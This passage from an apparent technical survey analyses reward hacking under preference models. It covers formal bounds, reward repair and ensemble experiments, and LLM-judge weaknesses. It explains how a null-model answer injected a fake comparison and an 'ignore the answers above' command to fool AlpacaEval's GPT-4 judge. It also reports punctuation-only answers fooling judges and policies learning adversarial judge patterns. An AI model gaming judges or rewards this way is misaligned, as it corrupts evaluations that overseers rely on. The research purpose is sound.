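where χ² is the sum of (p(y) − μ(y))²/μ(y) over all responses and measures how far p has moved from μ.

To prove the bound, we split f₁/σ₁ into ρf₂/σ₂ and an error that is uncorrelated with f₂ and has variance 1 − ρ². Under p, the first part averages ρφ₂(p, μ)/σ₂, and the error averages at most √((1 − ρ²) χ²) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Rearranging gives the result.

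Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the proxy margins are roughly normally distributed. A policy that keeps the half of μ's responses with the highest proxy margins has χ² = 1 and gains 0.80 standard deviations under the proxy. The bound subtracts 0.44 and guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40 standard deviations. A policy that keeps only the top 1 percent gains 2.67 standard deviations under the proxy, but χ² is now 99 and the bound subtracts 4.34, so it doesn't guarantee any true gain. The strict definition can't express that the same proxy can be safe for mild optimization and unsafe for strong optimization.

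The bound uses the correlation between f₁ and f₂, the margins against μ, rather than the correlation over pairs of responses. The two correlations are equal when margins are additive. In general, a proxy and a target can correlate positively over pairs because they share a cycle, yet disagree about which responses beat μ. The correlation between f₁ and f₂ is therefore the better requirement when the aim is to improve on μ (derived here).

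Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a penalty based on χ² divergence instead of the usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL grows more slowly than χ² when the policy favours responses that μ rarely gives. In their language-model experiment, the median true reward was slightly higher with χ² (16.94) than with KL (16.81). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps both conditions of their definition and builds on this approach.

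### A set of only two policies

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies the original definition of Skalse and colleagues to a set of two policies, the optimized policy and the reference policy. The optimized policy is optimal under the proxy, so the proxy never ranks it below the reference. The pair is therefore hackable only if the proxy strictly prefers the optimized policy and the target strictly prefers the reference.

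The paper's method starts with a handwritten reward and adds a learned correction. Each round trains a policy on the corrected reward, collects preferences between its trajectories and those of the reference policy, and refits the correction. The paper proves that if two successive rounds produce the same trained policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The corrected reward is then unhackable both on the two-policy set and in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues.

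The result follows because labels from the previous round already compare this policy with the reference. The corrected reward agrees with all those labels, and the policy is optimal for it, so none of the policy's trajectories ranks below a trajectory of the reference. The argument assumes that every pair of trajectories has a noiseless label and that people judge a trajectory by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones.

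The experiments instead used simulated, noisy labels based on total true reward. The trained policies still outperformed the reference policy in all four environments. But in the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse. A reward that is unhackable on two policies may still be hackable on the policies that further training would reach.

When the target is a preference relation, comparisons of this kind measure the relevant quantity directly. If annotators compare one response from p with one from μ on randomly chosen prompts, the share that p wins estimates its true win rate against μ. With 1,000 such comparisons, the estimate is accurate to about 3 percentage points, and no reward model is needed. It is therefore practical to test for hacking relative to a reference policy with human judges, but no finite number of comparisons could establish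 that a proxy is unhackable in the strict sense.

### Ignoring small reversals

Skalse and colleagues suggested ignoring reversals below some size. For preferences, one could call a proxy and a target ε-hackable if some policy p beats q under the proxy but loses to it under the target by more than ε. *The proxy and target are not ε-hackable if multiplying the proxy's margins by some positive constant c brings them all within ε of the target's* (derived here). Averages of the margins are then also within ε, so the proxy margin φ₁ and target margin φ₂ satisfy φ₂(p, q) ≥ cφ₁(p, q) − ε, which is greater than −ε whenever p beats q under the proxy. A model can meet this condition with enough data, whereas the strict definition requires exact proportionality.

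Formenti and colleagues' ε-adversarial triplets, introduced earlier, apply a tolerance to single pairs of responses. With ε = 0.3, for example, the proxy must favour a response that loses to the other in more than 80 percent of the true judgments.

The harm a triplet can do depends on how common its prompt is. If two policies behave differently on only one prompt in a thousand, their overall difference is at most a thousandth of the margin on that prompt. If a fraction w of prompts have an ε-adversarial triplet, some policy can win under the proxy on all of them and lose under the target by more than wε overall (derived here). Large policy-level reversals can also occur without any triplets, as in the earlier example where the proxy identified every winner correctly and still preferred a policy with a true win rate of 35 percent. Counting triplets therefore gives only a lower limit on how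 badly a proxy can mislead.

Formenti and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the target. They had it compare responses from a public data set, then trained five preference models, which can represent cyclic preferences, on its judgments. Each preference model started from a small Qwen model and was trained on about 10,000 comparisons, with no prompts shared between models.

On 37,614 held-out comparisons, the five-model ensemble's average prediction contradicted DeepSeek's verdict 24.3 percent of the time. The rate was 40.6 percent in the tenth of comparisons on which the models disagreed most and 8 percent in the tenth on which they disagreed least. Measuring disagreement requires no new labels, so it can help designers decide which comparisons to send to annotators. The closeness of the average prediction to 50 percent is a simpler signal and worked slightly better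 on these data. In the tenth of comparisons where the average was closest to 50 percent, it contradicted DeepSeek's verdict 47.5 percent of the time.

Each held-out comparison has only one verdict, so the 24.3 percent is not a count of ε-adversarial triplets. If DeepSeek prefers one response 70 percent of the time, even a perfect proxy will contradict its verdict 30 percent of the time.

The next experiment reduced this noise by collecting 11 verdicts per comparison. The researchers trained one language model, the Leader, to write responses on which the preference models would agree, and another, the Follower, to write alternatives on which they would disagree. The table compares this pair with the same two models before training, using 1,600 comparisons for each pair. A comparison counts as flagged if its disagreement is high enough to fall in the top tenth of comparisons from the untrained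 pair.

| Share of generated comparisons | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 19.4% | 34.3% |
| Reversed and flagged | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| Reversed and flagged, with a true margin above 0.3 | 7.0% | 2.6% |

Training more than doubled the number of flagged errors, which is what someone with a limited labelling budget would want. Errors did not become more common overall, and they were less common among flagged comparisons, where about 30 percent were reversed for the trained models, against roughly 44 percent for the untrained ones. This difference may simply be because the untrained models produced more near-ties, which are easy to reverse and are included in the first two rows.

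These results show that the ensemble is hackable against DeepSeek under the strict definition, because a single clear triplet suffices. They do not show hacking relative to a reference policy, since neither model learned to win under the ensemble. In a separate contest that comes closer to showing this, DeepSeek preferred the Leader's responses 54.9 percent of the time over those of a policy trained towards the unbeaten policy of one of the five preference models. If that preference model favoured the policy trained on it, as one would expect, this is a reversal between two policies. Deciding whether it is also hacking relative to a reference policy would require a contest with the model before training.

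No people took part in these experiments. Formenti and colleagues warn that the errors are relative to DeepSeek, which may have its own biases, rather than to human judgment.

### Win rates that rise while quality falls

Gupta and colleagues tracked the two win rates while training models to summarize posts and to act as helpful assistants. Every 500 steps, they compared the current policy with the starting one. The proxy was the preference or reward model used in training. Gemini 1.5 Flash stood in for the target and compared each pair of responses in both orders.

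All methods seemed to improve steadily when judged by the proxy, but not when judged by Gemini. On summarization, training on a reward model with a weak KL penalty kept the proxy win rate close to 100 percent while the win rate judged by Gemini kept falling. Direct preference optimization, which trains on the preference data without a separate reward model, also got substantially worse with prolonged training.

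If each policy is scored by its margin against the starting policy, a period in which the win rate rises under the proxy and falls under Gemini meets the strict definition. Once the proxy win rate has levelled off near 100 percent, the later policy no longer gains under the proxy, so a further fall under Gemini is not a strict reversal. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, however, a fall from 80 to 60 percent in the Gemini win rate would not count as hacking, because the policy would still beat the starting policy.

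The verdict also depends on the judge's instructions. On the assistant task, the method without pessimism mentioned earlier did very well when Gemini was the judge. Its responses were 40 to 50 percent longer than those of the pessimistic methods and were usually formatted as lists. The researchers then changed this stand-in for the target by telling Gemini to prefer helpful responses that were not overly verbose. On the same responses, the pessimistic methods did much better against the method without pessimism.

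In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case that needs no trained policy. They submitted a "null model", which gives the same answer to every instruction, to the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The benchmark used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to compare each submission's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's own. The null model won 76.9 percent of the time, or 86.5 percent after the benchmark's correction for length. The best verified model at the time had a corrected win rate of 57.5 percent.

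Answers that praised themselves or ordered the judge to choose them won less than 1 percent of the time. The successful answer imitated the layout of the judge's prompt. It included a command to ignore the answers above and a fake instruction, "Output nothing", with two empty answers. The judge then evaluated the fake comparison instead of the real one. When the null model's answer came second, the judge compared two identical empty answers and tended to pick the first, which the fake comparison labelled as the null model's. When the null model's answer came first, the trick worked by overwriting the other model's answer. A random search for a confusing prefix raised the corrected win rate from 76.8 to 86.5 percent. The search used instructions from a different data set, so the trick did not require access to the test questions.

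If people would prefer GPT-4's answers, this is a strict reversal between two policies. If the judge's preferences also correlate with people's on ordinary answers, it is hacking relative to a reference policy, with GPT-4 as the reference and the search as the optimization. Zheng and colleagues assumed, without testing, that people would give the null model a win rate of zero. The assumption is safe here because the null model's answer ignores the question, but it would be less safe for a cheating answer that also contained a plausible response.

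Later work found similar weaknesses in newer judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, as correct up to 35 percent of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 were also susceptible. The target here is correctness, which needs neither a human nor a model as a stand-in. A policy that always answers with a colon would outscore an honest policy that the judge accepts less often, so the judge and the target form a hackable pair in the original sense for rewards. Judges trained specifically to resist such answers accepted almost none of them, but resistance to one trick does not guarantee resistance to others. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found no judge configuration that was robust throughout, and even small changes in formatting or wording caused errors.

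Training can also find such tricks without anyone designing them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that reason before deciding scored well with a stronger "gold-standard" judge. But with enough training, a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B learned adversarial patterns that worked on much stronger judges, including gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. This weakens all evidence that uses a second model as a stand-in for the target. If the proxy and the stand-in share a weakness, both win rates rise together and no reversal shows up under any definition, even if people would prefer the original responses.

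Human votes don't have that weakness, but *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows that strategic votes, prompts and entries can raise an unchanged model by up to 45 places in a ranking built from such votes.
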